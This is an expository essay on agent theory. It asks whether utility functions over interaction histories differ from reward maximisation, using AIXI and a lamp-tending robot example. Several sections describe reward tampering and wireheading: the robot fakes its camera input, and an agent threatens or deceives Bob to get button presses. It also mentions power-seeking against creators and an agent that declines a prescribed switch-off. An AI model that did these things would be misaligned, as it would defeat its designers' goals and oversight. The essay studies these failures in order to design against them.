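# Utility functions over interaction histories that do not reduce to a reward signal

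## Agents, histories and two ways of scoring them

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent that maximises expected utility takes the actions whose possible outcomes score highest on average. In artificial intelligence, this number has usually come from outside the agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a reward at each step along with its other input, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. A smaller body of theory studies agents that receive no reward and instead compute a score from their interaction history, the complete record of what they have done and perceived. Most people who proposed these functions wanted to give an agent a goal beyond a high reading on an input channel. Many of the functions fail to do this, either because they are just reward in another notation or because an agent can score well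 on them by tampering with its own senses.

### The setting

At each step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{E}$. The agent receives only this percept, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and, if the design uses reward, a number $r_t$, in which case $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and environment as computers connected by two tapes, each written by one computer and read by the other. Each computer also has a private work tape.

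The history up to step $t$ is the sequence $h_{1:t}=a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t$. In this setting, anything may depend on the whole history, whereas much of reinforcement learning assumes that a current "state" summarizes everything that matters about the past.

The discussion below uses an invented example in which a robot has to keep a lamp lit. At each step, the robot can relight the lamp, wait, or hang a photograph of a lit lamp in front of its camera. The camera then returns one of two observations, "bright" or "dark". A three-step history might be (relight, dark), (relight, bright), (wait, bright).

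A policy gives a probability for each action after every history, $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$, where $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. An environment does the same for percepts, $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the probability of a whole history as the product of these terms:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\,\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i).$$

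The agent does not know which environment it faces. It has a belief distribution instead, a weight $w_\nu>0$ for each environment in some class, and the weights yield a single blended prediction

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

where the double bar means "if the agent takes these actions". Bayes' rule then shifts the weights towards the environments that predicted the history well. Suppose the robot starts with two hypotheses of equal weight. If the wick is sound, relighting gives "bright" nine times in ten; if it is damp, five times in ten. The robot relights once and the camera still reports "dark". The sound wick now has $0.5\times0.1=0.05$ to its credit and the damp wick $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, so their new weights are one sixth and five sixths. The robot's probability that another attempt will give "bright" is $\tfrac16\times0.9+\tfrac56\times0.5$,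 or about 0.57.

What remains is to say how good a policy is. The expected value of a policy is its average score over all the ways the history may continue, each weighted by its probability. For an agent that collects reward, the score is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, Kim and Lee's version is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big].$$

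The factor $1-\gamma$ only keeps the total between 0 and 1 when each reward lies in that range.

### AIXI

Most of this literature starts from AIXI, Hutter's idealised reinforcement learner. AIXI is the optimal policy for the blended prediction $\xi$ when the class contains every computable environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its choice at step $k$ in one line (with the letter for the machine changed here to $T$):

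$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,T(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $m$ is the last step of the agent's life, $q$ is a program that might be the environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $T$ is a universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions and outputs percepts. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program that would produce exactly these percepts in response to these actions, and weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The agent learns only by ruling out programs that contradict the history so far. The square bracket is the total reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums describe planning in order of time. The agent takes the best action, averages over the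 environment's possible responses, takes the best action after that, and so on to step $m$.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under these weights, though another agent may earn more in a particular environment (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). Nobody can build AIXI, because no algorithm computes its actions. Hutter called it limit-computable, which means that a program could print a series of provisional answers and eventually settle on the right one, without anybody knowing when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI with an endless, discounted future, as originally defined, is not even limit-computable. An agent that comes within some small $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is limit-computable, given a slightly different definition of value.

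### Bob and the button

Hutter expressed the agent's goals as a reward so that humans could set them. He wrote in 2003 that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and that they want to be the ones who dictate what is good and what is wrong.

Heinisch's 2012 blog post *Universal agents and utility functions* objects to AIXI's use of reward with an example in which the agent gets reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. The agent could get him to push it by furthering his goals, but a sufficiently capable agent could also threaten him, deceive him, or get another human to replace him. Replacing Bob with a small box that computes the reward and displays it on a screen helps little, because the agent might reprogram the box. AIXI's formula doesn't rank any of these routes below honestly furthering Bob's goals, because it contains the sum of rewards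 $r_k+\cdots+r_m$ and no term for Bob.

Hutter anticipated part of this in his 2012 overview. He imagined AIXI in a humanoid robot with a human teacher, and listed manipulating or threatening the teacher for more reward among the behaviours to examine. He was less worried about the agent hacking the reward system directly, which he thought unlikely because the agent would die and its long-term reward would be small. That reasoning applies to a robot that neglects its battery, but not to Heinisch's cases, in which the agent controls Bob or the box and survives.

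A comment under the post *Save the princess* raises another objection to the Bob argument. The commenter writes that reward need not come from a mechanism the agent can influence, and that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not have blackmailed its programmers with any amount of computing power, because all it could do was move pieces on a board. This is right about Deep Blue, and it limits the conclusion to agents whose actions can influence the source of their reward. But AIXI's class of environments includes every environment in which some sequence of actions can influence that source, and a robot among people is in one of them. Deep Blue is also an odd example of an agent with a reward signal, because it scored positions with its own code and nobody sent it a number after each move.

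The complaint has a more general form that does not depend on a human pressing a button. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, observes that AIXI can optimise only the input it receives, not aspects of the world it cannot observe, so given the chance it would take over its input channel and arrange to observe good things. This is usually called wireheading. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose replacing the reward sum in AIXI, which is Hutter's own model. They worry that AIXI's drive to maximise returns would arguably lead it to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

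### Step utility and lifetime utility

The replacement comes in two forms. A step utility $u(h)$ scores each finite history as it stands, and the agent adds up the scores with discount weights. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, works this way, with scores between 0 and 1. Writing $d(k)$ for the weight on a score $k$ steps ahead (often $\gamma^k$), $t$ for the present step and $\rho$ for the probabilities that the agent's beliefs give to the next observation, his value of a possible future history is

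$$v_t(h)=d(|h|-t)\,u(h)+\max_{a}v_t(ha),\qquad v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao).$$

The value of a history is its own discounted score plus the value of the best continuation. Hibbard describes several special cases, including a goal-seeking agent, for which $u(h)=1$ at the step where it reaches its goal, which happens at most once in any history, and $u(h)=0$ at every other step. If the weights halve at each step, each step of delay halves the agent's score.

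A lifetime utility $U$ assigns one number to an entire history, and that number need not be a sum over steps. In AIXI's formula, Heinisch replaces $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ with $U(a_1e_1\ldots a_me_m)$ and leaves the programs, their weights and the planning unchanged. Wyeth and Hutter do the same for histories that may be infinite or may terminate, and define the value of a policy as the expectation of $U$ over all of them. Percepts no longer need to include a reward, so they can consist of observations alone.

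Reward is a special case of both. If the percepts do contain rewards, the step utility

$$u(h_{1:t})=r_t$$

reads the number off the last percept and ignores everything else in the history, and Hibbard's agent becomes an ordinary reinforcement learner. The corresponding lifetime utility is the return,

$$U(h_{1:\infty})=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}r_t.$$

More generally, any step utility yields a lifetime utility when one puts $u(h_{1:t})$ in the place of $r_t$ in this sum. It makes no difference that Hibbard counts his weights from the present step and the sum above counts from the first. With geometric weights the two totals differ by a constant factor and by terms that are already past, and neither affects which action is best. (With other weights it can matter, because the agent's trade-off between two future steps may shift as they come nearer.)

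Because utility functions include rewards as a special case, Heinisch concludes that specifying a utility function is strictly harder than using rewards, since someone has to know the function in advance, and also strictly safer. The claim about difficulty seems right. Bob can decide case by case whether to push the button, and can change his mind, but whoever specifies $U$ must say beforehand how to recognise what Bob values in a stream of actions and percepts. The claim about safety is too strong. The wider class contains a function at least as good as the best reward scheme, but it also contains many that are worse, and knowing that the class is wider doesn't help the designer tell which are which.

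In both forms, the agent's own code computes the score from the history instead of receiving it from outside. Hibbard notes in an aside that the agent in his paper computes utility and does not get it as a reward. In Hutter's picture of the tapes, an internal score stays on the agent's work tape, which the model assumes the environment cannot alter. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI, being incomputable, lies outside its own class of computable environments and so cannot regard itself as part of the world it acts on. A physical machine, however, is part of its world, and its utility function is stored in memory that something might overwrite.

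The term "internal" also doesn't specify what the function depends on. In the lamp example, let $u(h)=1$ if the last observation is "bright" and 0 if it is "dark", with $\gamma=0.9$. The history given earlier (relight, dark; relight, bright; wait, bright) has step scores 0, 1 and 1, which total $0+0.9+0.81=1.71$ without using any reward. Now suppose the robot hangs up the photograph at the second step instead of relighting the lamp. The camera still reports "dark, bright, bright", so the total is again 1.71, although the lamp is out. A lifetime utility equal to the longest unbroken run of "bright" also gives both histories the same score, 2.

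The robot would prefer the photograph. After the first failed attempt, relighting gives "bright" with probability 0.57, while the photograph gives it with certainty if both hypotheses about the wick agree on how a photograph affects the camera. The photograph is a simple version of a delusion box, a device with which an agent can set its own observations. Removing Bob and his button has not removed the problem, because this utility function depends only on the camera.

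However, the history contains more than the camera's output, and a function of the history can use the rest. Let $u$ be 1 if the last observation is "bright" and the robot has never hung up the photograph, and 0 otherwise. The history without the photograph still scores 1.71, while the history with it drops to 0. But the designer had to anticipate the photograph, and a robot that held a torch up to the lens would still get the full score.

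## What is required, and three ways of collapsing into reward

A robot that loses its score for good once it has hung up the photograph needs a utility function that depends on more than recent percepts. It may have hung the photograph a thousand steps ago, and every step since may have been (wait, bright), just as it might be beside a lit lamp. Functions of this kind are the likeliest candidates for goals that go beyond reward, and two clauses describe them. The function must give a real number to every possible history, and there must be no $n$ for which it has a fixed window of $n$ steps. (A function has such a window if its value depends only on the last $n$ actions and percepts.)

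### The two clauses

The utility function must score every possible history because the agent averages over all the histories that might follow, and a single missing score leaves the average undefined for any policy that could lead to that history. The designer can't skip histories that seem absurd, since an agent like AIXI gives some probability to every finite one. Hibbard's step utility scores every finite history. Wyeth and Hutter's lifetime utility scores infinite ones too, but they set no condition about windows.

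For the window clause, write $h^{(n)}$ for the last $n$ action-percept pairs of a finite history $h$, and $|h|$ for its length. A function $u$ has no fixed window if

$$\text{for every } n \text{ there are } h,h' \text{ with } |h|=|h'|>n,\quad h^{(n)}=h'^{(n)}\quad\text{and}\quad u(h)\neq u(h').$$

Each $n$ may have a different pair of histories. A function that depends only on the last million steps fails, because no such pair exists once $n$ reaches a million. The two histories should have equal length, since otherwise a function that equals 1 on even-numbered steps would qualify even though it depends only on the step number.

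The clause's test applies only to finite histories, because an infinite history has no last $n$ steps. If the agent's life has a fixed length $m$, as in AIXI's formula, no function can pass the test, because two histories that agree on their last $m$ steps are the same history. In that case the clause makes sense only for windows much shorter than $m$.

No published source seems to state the window clause as a condition. The closest is an argument in Turner's *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019) about rewards that depend only on an agent's last $n$ observations.

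### What a window cannot tell apart

Turner starts by granting the designer a perfect judge of images. Given a picture from the agent's camera, the reward function returns the rating that a moral and intelligent person would give it after long reflection. Even this person could not rate many pictures, because the same picture can come from very different situations. A black image could mean almost anything, and a picture of people dying might be real or doctored. In symbols, let $g(s)$ be the observation that the world produces when it is in state $s$. If $g(s)=g(s')$, then every reward function $R$ on observations has

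$$R(g(s))=R(g(s')),$$

however much better $s$ is than $s'$.

The designer therefore has to choose rewards that will steer the agent's behaviour, not simply rate what it sees, and this requires knowing what the agent can do. Turner's example is a reward proportional to the number of blue pixels in view. It might lead the agent to look at blue objects, but the agent would score higher by showing itself a solid blue image for ever, if it can. A comment under the post describes an agent meant to gather the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding it for blue in its view may work well if it can only pick up and move blocks, but won't work if it also has a brush and blue paint. Turner concludes that whether a reward function is aligned depends on the environment it is used in.

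The argument concerns a farsighted agent that can work out its best policy. Turner thinks it also holds for rewards on the last $n$ observations if $n$ is not "ridiculously large", but gives no proof. A calculation with the lamp shows why the agent's foresight and the size of $n$ both matter. Suppose that the robot scores 1 at each step where the camera reports "bright" and none of its last $n$ actions was hanging the photograph, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the lamp goes out after every step and that relighting it works with probability $p$. Then

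$$\text{relighting for ever: } \frac{p}{1-\gamma},\qquad\qquad \text{hanging the photograph at once: } \frac{\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the robot hangs the photograph, it scores zero for $n$ steps, until the action drops out of the window, and full marks from then on. It prefers the photograph whenever $\gamma^n>p$. If relighting works half the time and $\gamma=0.9$, the window must be at least seven steps long to deter it. At $\gamma=0.99$, the window must be at least 69 steps long. A long enough window can deter a particular trick, but the required length grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A utility function that gives zero at every step after the robot hangs the photograph deters it at any discount factor.

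Turner contrasts windowed rewards with a function that grades whole histories, such as one that gives 1 to every history that leads to something better than the present and 0 to the rest. But those are histories of the universe, and an agent has only its interaction history. Without the window, the score can depend on things the agent did or perceived long ago, but still not on things that never reached its record. If someone replaces the lamp with a photograph while the robot waits, the robot's record may be exactly what it would have been beside a lit lamp, and then no function of the record can give the two cases different scores.

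Turner also concedes that the problem disappears when the world is fully observed, meaning that each observation determines the state of the world. Turner cites a theorem that in deterministic environments with finitely many states, there is always a reward on the current observation whose only optimal policy is a desirable one. If the robot's percept included the true state of the lamp, "1 if the lamp is lit" would be a good goal with a window of one step. Turner adds that richer observations probably ease the problem even where they don't remove it. One commenter asked whether an agent in a fully observed world would still tamper with its input if it could. Turner replied that the post was making a different point, which was that with partial observation, a limited class of rewards might contain no function whose best policy is good, so skill in choosing among them wouldn't help.

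The theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, and a designer would still have to find it. But the concession shows that long memory is useful only to the extent that percepts leave out things the designer cares about, as they nearly always do for a robot with a camera.

### Three senses of collapse

The complaint that a utility function is "really just reward" can mean three things, and one may apply to a function even if the others don't.

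Reducing to a reward signal may mean that the utility function only reads off a reward or some window of recent percepts. The simplest case is $u(h_{1:t})=r_t$. The window clause tests for this, and one can check it from the formula alone, without knowing the environment.

Collapsing into reward may mean that the utility function can be rewritten as a sum of rewards with the same best policies. The two totals need not be equal. If one is always $a$ times the other plus $b$, with $a>0$, they rank all policies in the same order. Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* uses such a relation to prove that utility-maximising and reward-maximising agents choose the same policies under certain conditions. How much this collapse matters depends on what information the reward at each step can use. If it can use the whole history, every step utility is already a reward, with $r_t=u(h_{1:t})$, and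 the rewriting changes only the name. If a reward based on the last percept alone is enough, the designer has gained nothing by moving to histories.

Collapsing into reward may also mean that the agent's best policy is to take control of its input and produce high-scoring percepts. Whether this happens depends on both the function and the environment. If a robot scores 1 for "bright" and its world contains no photographs, torches or other ways to fool the camera, it can do no better than tend the lamp. In the fully observed world, "1 if the lamp is lit" depends on a single percept and still gives the robot no reason to tamper with anything.

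### Five test cases

A world with only two percepts, 0 and 1, is enough to distinguish these meanings. The table gives five scores. The total of 1s and the policy test are lifetime utilities, and the other three are step utilities.

| Score | Free of a fixed window? | Same best policies as a reward on the last percept? | Can the agent get the top score by controlling its percepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
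| The last percept | No | Yes | Yes, with 1s |
| Number of 1s among the last four percepts | No | Yes | Yes, with 1s |
| 1 if the count of 1s so far is even, else 0 | Yes | No | Yes, with an even count and then 0s |
| Total of 1s over the lifetime | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 1s |
| 1 if all actions match a policy $P$, else 0 | Yes | No | Only if $P$ does so |

The last percept is a reward signal by another name. Counting over the last four percepts looks like a small step towards memory. The strings 0111 and 1111 agree on their last three digits and score 3 and 4, so the function has no window of three steps, but it has one of four. When the agent adds up these scores with discounting, each 1 counts at the step when it arrives and at the next three. Writing $e_t$ for the percept at step $t$, the sum is

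$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,(e_t+e_{t-1}+e_{t-2}+e_{t-3})=(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}e_t,$$

where percepts before the first step count as 0. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is 3.439 times the ordinary return, and the agent behaves exactly as if its reward were the last percept. Not every four-step function reduces so neatly. One that pays only for four 1s in a row gives nothing for a string that alternates between 0 and 1. But a designer can always bundle four percepts into a single larger one, of which there are sixteen, and the function then reads only the latest bundle. Turner notes that reinforcement learners for Atari games may receive the last four frames together for this sort of reason, since four steps may fully determine what happens next in such a game.

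Parity, the question of whether the count of 1s is even, passes the window clause. For any $n$, a 1 followed by $n$ zeros and a 0 followed by $n$ zeros agree on their last $n$ digits, but the count is odd in the first string and even in the second. No fixed window is therefore enough to determine parity, though an agent can track it with a single bit of memory that it flips each time a 1 arrives. A small box between the environment and the agent could keep that bit and send it as a reward, much like the box that replaced Bob and his button. Results about rewards with finite memory differ from results about windows because a function can depend on every percept the agent has received and still need almost no memory.

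Parity isn't equivalent to a reward on the last percept, because the value of a 1 depends on what came before. After an odd count the agent wants exactly one more 1, and after an even count it wants none. (As a lifetime utility for endless histories, parity would fail the other clause. If the 1s never stop, their number is neither even nor odd, and the function gives no number at all.)

The total of 1s is a more serious problem for the window clause. The same two strings have totals of 1 and 0 for every $n$, so this lifetime utility has no fixed window and depends on every step of the agent's life. Yet it is also the return of an agent whose reward at each step is its latest percept. (In an endless life, the total must be discounted to stay finite, which makes it the discounted return.) If the percept is Bob's button, the clause admits the objective that utility functions were supposed to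 replace.

Applying the clause only to step utilities doesn't repair this. Let $u(h)$ be the number of 1s so far, which has no fixed window either. When the agent adds up these scores with discounting, a 1 that arrives at step $s$ counts at that step and at every later one:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}e_s=\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}e_s\sum_{t=s}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{s-1}e_s.$$

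At $\gamma=0.9$ the result is ten times the ordinary return. Hibbard's rule that each score lies between 0 and 1 would exclude a running count, which has no upper limit, but a bounded version is easy to find. If $u(h_{1:t})=(1-\gamma)\sum_{s\le t}\gamma^{s-1}e_s$, the discounted sum of the scores is a return with $\gamma^2$ in place of $\gamma$, so the agent still maximises reward but discounts future rewards more heavily.

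### A utility function for any behaviour

The remaining test case fails in another way, because it shows that every behaviour is optimal under some utility function over histories. Let $P$ be a policy that prescribes one definite action after every history, and let $U$ be 1 if all the agent's actions match $P$ and 0 otherwise. $U$ has no fixed window, because if a history of more than $n$ steps follows $P$ throughout, changing only its first action lowers $U$ from 1 to 0 and leaves the last $n$ steps the same. An agent that maximises $U$ has no special interest in its percepts, and it won't seize its input unless $P$ prescribes that. But its best policy is $P$, and any such policy can be chosen as $P$.

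The match has to cover the whole history. Suppose instead that the agent scores 1 for each action that matches $P$, with $\gamma=0.9$. $P$ is to wait twice, switch itself off at the third step, and wait at every later step if it is still running. Switching off as prescribed earns $1+0.9+0.81=2.71$ in total. Refusing loses the 0.81 but keeps the agent running, and matching $P$ from the fourth step onwards adds 7.29, for a total of 9.19, so the agent does better by disobeying $P$ once. If a single mismatch sets all later scores to 0, refusing earns only 1.9, so the agent switches itself off.

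According to coherence arguments, an agent should act as if it assigned consistent numbers to outcomes and maximised their expected value, because otherwise it will pass up something it could have had for certain. For example, someone who would pay a little to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea can end up with the original drink and less money. Some writers concluded that a very capable AI system, which would avoid such losses, must pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out this reply. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates it with a creature that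 just twitches, and notes that others had made the observation before Shah.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use a closely related construction for the opposite purpose. They propose using a user's feedback to train a model of what the user wants, which then supplies an agent's rewards. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they take the set $H$ of all histories in which the agent behaves as it should, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in $H$. They claim that if $H$ is not empty, any optimal policy for this reward stays in $H$ with probability 1.

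The claim also requires that some policy be able to remain in $H$ whatever the environment does. If $H$ contained only histories in which relighting the lamp always works, it would not be empty, but no policy could guarantee staying in it with a damp wick. With this added condition the argument is sound, but proving that such a reward exists settles little. Leike and colleagues go on to ask whether a model could represent the reward, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases.

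Shah's objection to utility functions over histories is strongest against someone who observes an agent and reports that it maximises one, because that report is consistent with any behaviour. The objection is weaker against a designer who writes the function first. "Bright, and never with the photograph" specifies which outcomes count, so a designer could write it without knowing how to keep a lamp alight and leave the robot to find out. To write the policy test, however, the designer must already have $P$, and could run it directly without any maximising.

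Requiring utility functions to be short would exclude most of these empty cases. With two actions and two percepts there are $4^{30}$, or about $10^{18}$, possible histories before the thirty-first step, and an arbitrary policy needs a separate entry for each. But the requirement would not exclude "1 if every action so far was a twitch", which is as short as any function about lamps. *Comment on Coherence arguments* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Any such connection would have to come from something besides the existence of a utility function, since the twitching creature has one too.

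The window clause is not sufficient either. It rules out the crudest cases, where the score depends only on the latest reward or a recent stretch of percepts, but it allows both the plain return and a function that merely encodes a policy.

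## When a history utility can be rewritten as a sum of rewards

Any step utility can serve as a reward if the reward may depend on the whole history. A lifetime utility instead gives a single number for a whole life. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Armstrong proves that such a utility can always be converted into rewards if the agent's life has a fixed length. The reward at each step is the change in the agent's expected lifetime utility.

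### Paying for changes in the forecast

Suppose that the agent lives for $m$ steps and that $U$ scores complete histories. Pick any policy $\pi^0$ and keep it fixed. It serves only as a yardstick, and the agent need never follow it. For each history $h$, let $W(h)$ be the expected value of $U$ if the agent followed $\pi^0$ from $h$ onwards. The reward at step $t$ is the change in this forecast:

$$r_t=W(h_{1:t})-W(h_{1:t-1}).$$

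When the agent adds up its rewards, every forecast between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}r_t=W(h_{1:m})-W(\varnothing)=U(h_{1:m})-W(\varnothing).$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty history. The history is complete after step $m$, so the forecast $W(h_{1:m})$ equals $U$. The starting forecast $W(\varnothing)$ is the same whatever the agent does. Each policy's expected total reward is therefore its expected utility minus a constant, so both rank policies in the same order.

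Suppose the agent receives three percepts, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $U$ is 1 if at least two of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The forecast of $U$ starts at 1/2. A 1 at the first step raises it to 3/4, because the agent then needs only one more 1 from the two remaining percepts.

| Percepts | First payment | Second payment | Third payment | Total | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 | +1/2 | 1 |
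| 1, 1, 0 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 | +1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | +1/4 | −1/4 | +1/2 | +1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −1/4 | +1/4 | +1/2 | +1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |

The rewards always sum to $U-\tfrac12$. The reward for a final 1 is 0 after 1, 1, because the result is already certain, and 1/2 after 1, 0. So these rewards depend on the past as well as on the last percept.

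The agent has no influence in this example, but the sum also works when it does. Suppose the agent can replace the third percept with a guaranteed 1, and let $\pi^0$ be the policy of never doing so. The rewards in the table stay the same. An agent that uses the option gets $U=1$ unless its first two percepts are both 0, so its expected utility is 3/4. Its expected total reward is 1/4, again lower by exactly 1/2.

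The cancellation works for any function $W$ that equals $U$ on complete histories, so $W$ need not be a forecast. If $W$ is 0 on every incomplete history, for example, the agent gets no reward until the last step and then receives the whole of $U$. This makes the theorem less surprising, because a single final reward calculated from the entire history already counts as a sum of rewards. Spreading the reward over earlier steps helps an agent that learns by trial and error, since it gets feedback sooner, but makes no difference to one that plans perfectly.

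Armstrong defines his utility functions over worlds, which include the agent's history and much that the agent never perceives. The proof still works if $U$ is replaced by the agent's estimate of $U$ at the end of its life.

### Lives without a last step

For an agent that may live for ever, the conversion from reward to utility remains easy. Armstrong shows that if the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, some bounded utility function ranks the policies in the same way. The other direction is harder. The payments now have to offset the discounting, so the reward becomes

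$$r_t=\frac{W(h_{1:t})-W(h_{1:t-1})}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

The discounted total of the first $n$ rewards is $W(h_{1:n})-W(\varnothing)$, and the question is whether $W(h_{1:n})$ approaches $U$ as $n$ grows. Armstrong requires that $U$ "asymptotically ignores the future", which means that whatever happens after step $n$ can change the expected utility only by an amount that shrinks to zero. (The condition is a relative of the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter require of their utility functions.)

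Even when a history utility can be written as a discounted sum of rewards, the rewards can grow without limit, because each is the step's contribution to the utility divided by $\gamma^{t-1}$. Suppose an agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and its utility is the sum of $0.99^{t-1}$ over the steps $t$ at which it chooses $a$. This utility never exceeds 100. To represent it with $\gamma=0.9$, the reward for choosing $a$ at step $t$ must be $1.1^{t-1}$, which is about 107 at step 50 and keeps growing. If the utility's weights shrink more slowly than any geometric series, as $1/t^2$ does, the rewards grow without limit at every discount factor below 1.

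Armstrong also gives a utility function for which the construction fails outright. Let $U$ be 1 if the agent never takes action $b$ and 0 if it ever does, and let $\pi^0$ be "always $b$". Every forecast is then 0, because $\pi^0$ takes $b$ next whatever has happened so far. All the rewards are therefore 0, so the reward-maximiser has no reason to prefer one policy to another, even though "always $a$" achieves a utility of 1.

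The construction fails in Armstrong's example because of the choice of $\pi^0$, not because of $U$. If $\pi^0$ is "always $a$", the forecast is 1 until the agent first takes $b$ and 0 from then on. The agent gets a reward of $-1$ for its first $b$ and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, these rewards sum to $U-1$, so the construction represents $U$ with this choice of $\pi^0$.

Discounting changes the answer, because the penalty for a first $b$ at step $t$ would have to be $1/\gamma^{t-1}$. No bounded reward can match $U$ if the discount weights have a finite sum. The utility of taking $a$ forever differs by 1 from the utility of taking $a$ for $n$ steps and then $b$, for every $n$. But the discounted returns differ only in the rewards after step $n$, and that difference tends to zero as $n$ grows.

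A bounded reward can still give the right best policy. If the agent earns 1 for every $a$, it will always choose $a$. But the reward misranks policies that fall short of the ideal, which matters when the agent cannot guarantee the ideal. Let $U$ be 1 if the robot's camera never reports "dark" and 0 otherwise, and suppose the robot must choose between two lamps. The first is certain to go dark at step 200. The second goes dark at the first step with probability 1 in 100 and otherwise stays lit forever. Their expected utilities are 0 and 0.99. Suppose instead that the robot gets a reward of $-1$ at the first "dark", with $\gamma=0.9$. Discounting shrinks the penalty at step 200 to less than a billionth, while the expected penalty at the first step is 0.01, so the robot chooses the lamp that is certain to fail. A larger penalty scales both numbers equally, so the robot's choice stays the same.

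Some utility functions cannot be written as a sum of rewards, even if the rewards can be arbitrarily large and depend on the entire past. Let $U$ be 1 if the percept 1 arrives infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the running total of some such rewards, after rescaling, converged to $U$ on every history. Now suppose the agent receives 1s until the total exceeds 2/3, which must happen because an endless run of 1s would take it to 1. The agent then receives 0s until the total falls below 1/3, then 1s again, and the pattern repeats forever. The resulting history contains infinitely many 1s, but its running total never converges, which contradicts the assumption.

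### Axioms for an ordinary reward

The rewards discussed so far could depend on the agent's whole history. Reinforcement learners usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received reward. Whether the hypothesis is true for Markov rewards depends on which preferences an agent may have.

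The usual starting point is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, here probability distributions over finite histories. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing both of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
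- Continuity: if $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some function $u$ of the history.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that these axioms already provide a reward. When a step $x$ follows the history $h$, the agent can receive $u(hx)-u(h)$, and these payments add up in the same way as Armstrong's. But this reward may require a complete memory of the past. To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It requires that if a step $x$ comes before both $A$ and $B$, the agent's preference between them becomes $\gamma(x)$ times as strong, with $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1. Because preferences have no strength of their own, they express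 this as indifference between two lotteries:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,xA+\tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,xB+\tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\,A.$$

If $A$ is worth 8, $B$ is worth 2, and $x$ is worth nothing in itself but halves the value of what follows, both sides are worth 10/3. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if

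$$u(xh)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h),\qquad u(\varnothing)=0,$$

so the reward $r$ and the discount $\gamma$ depend only on the step.

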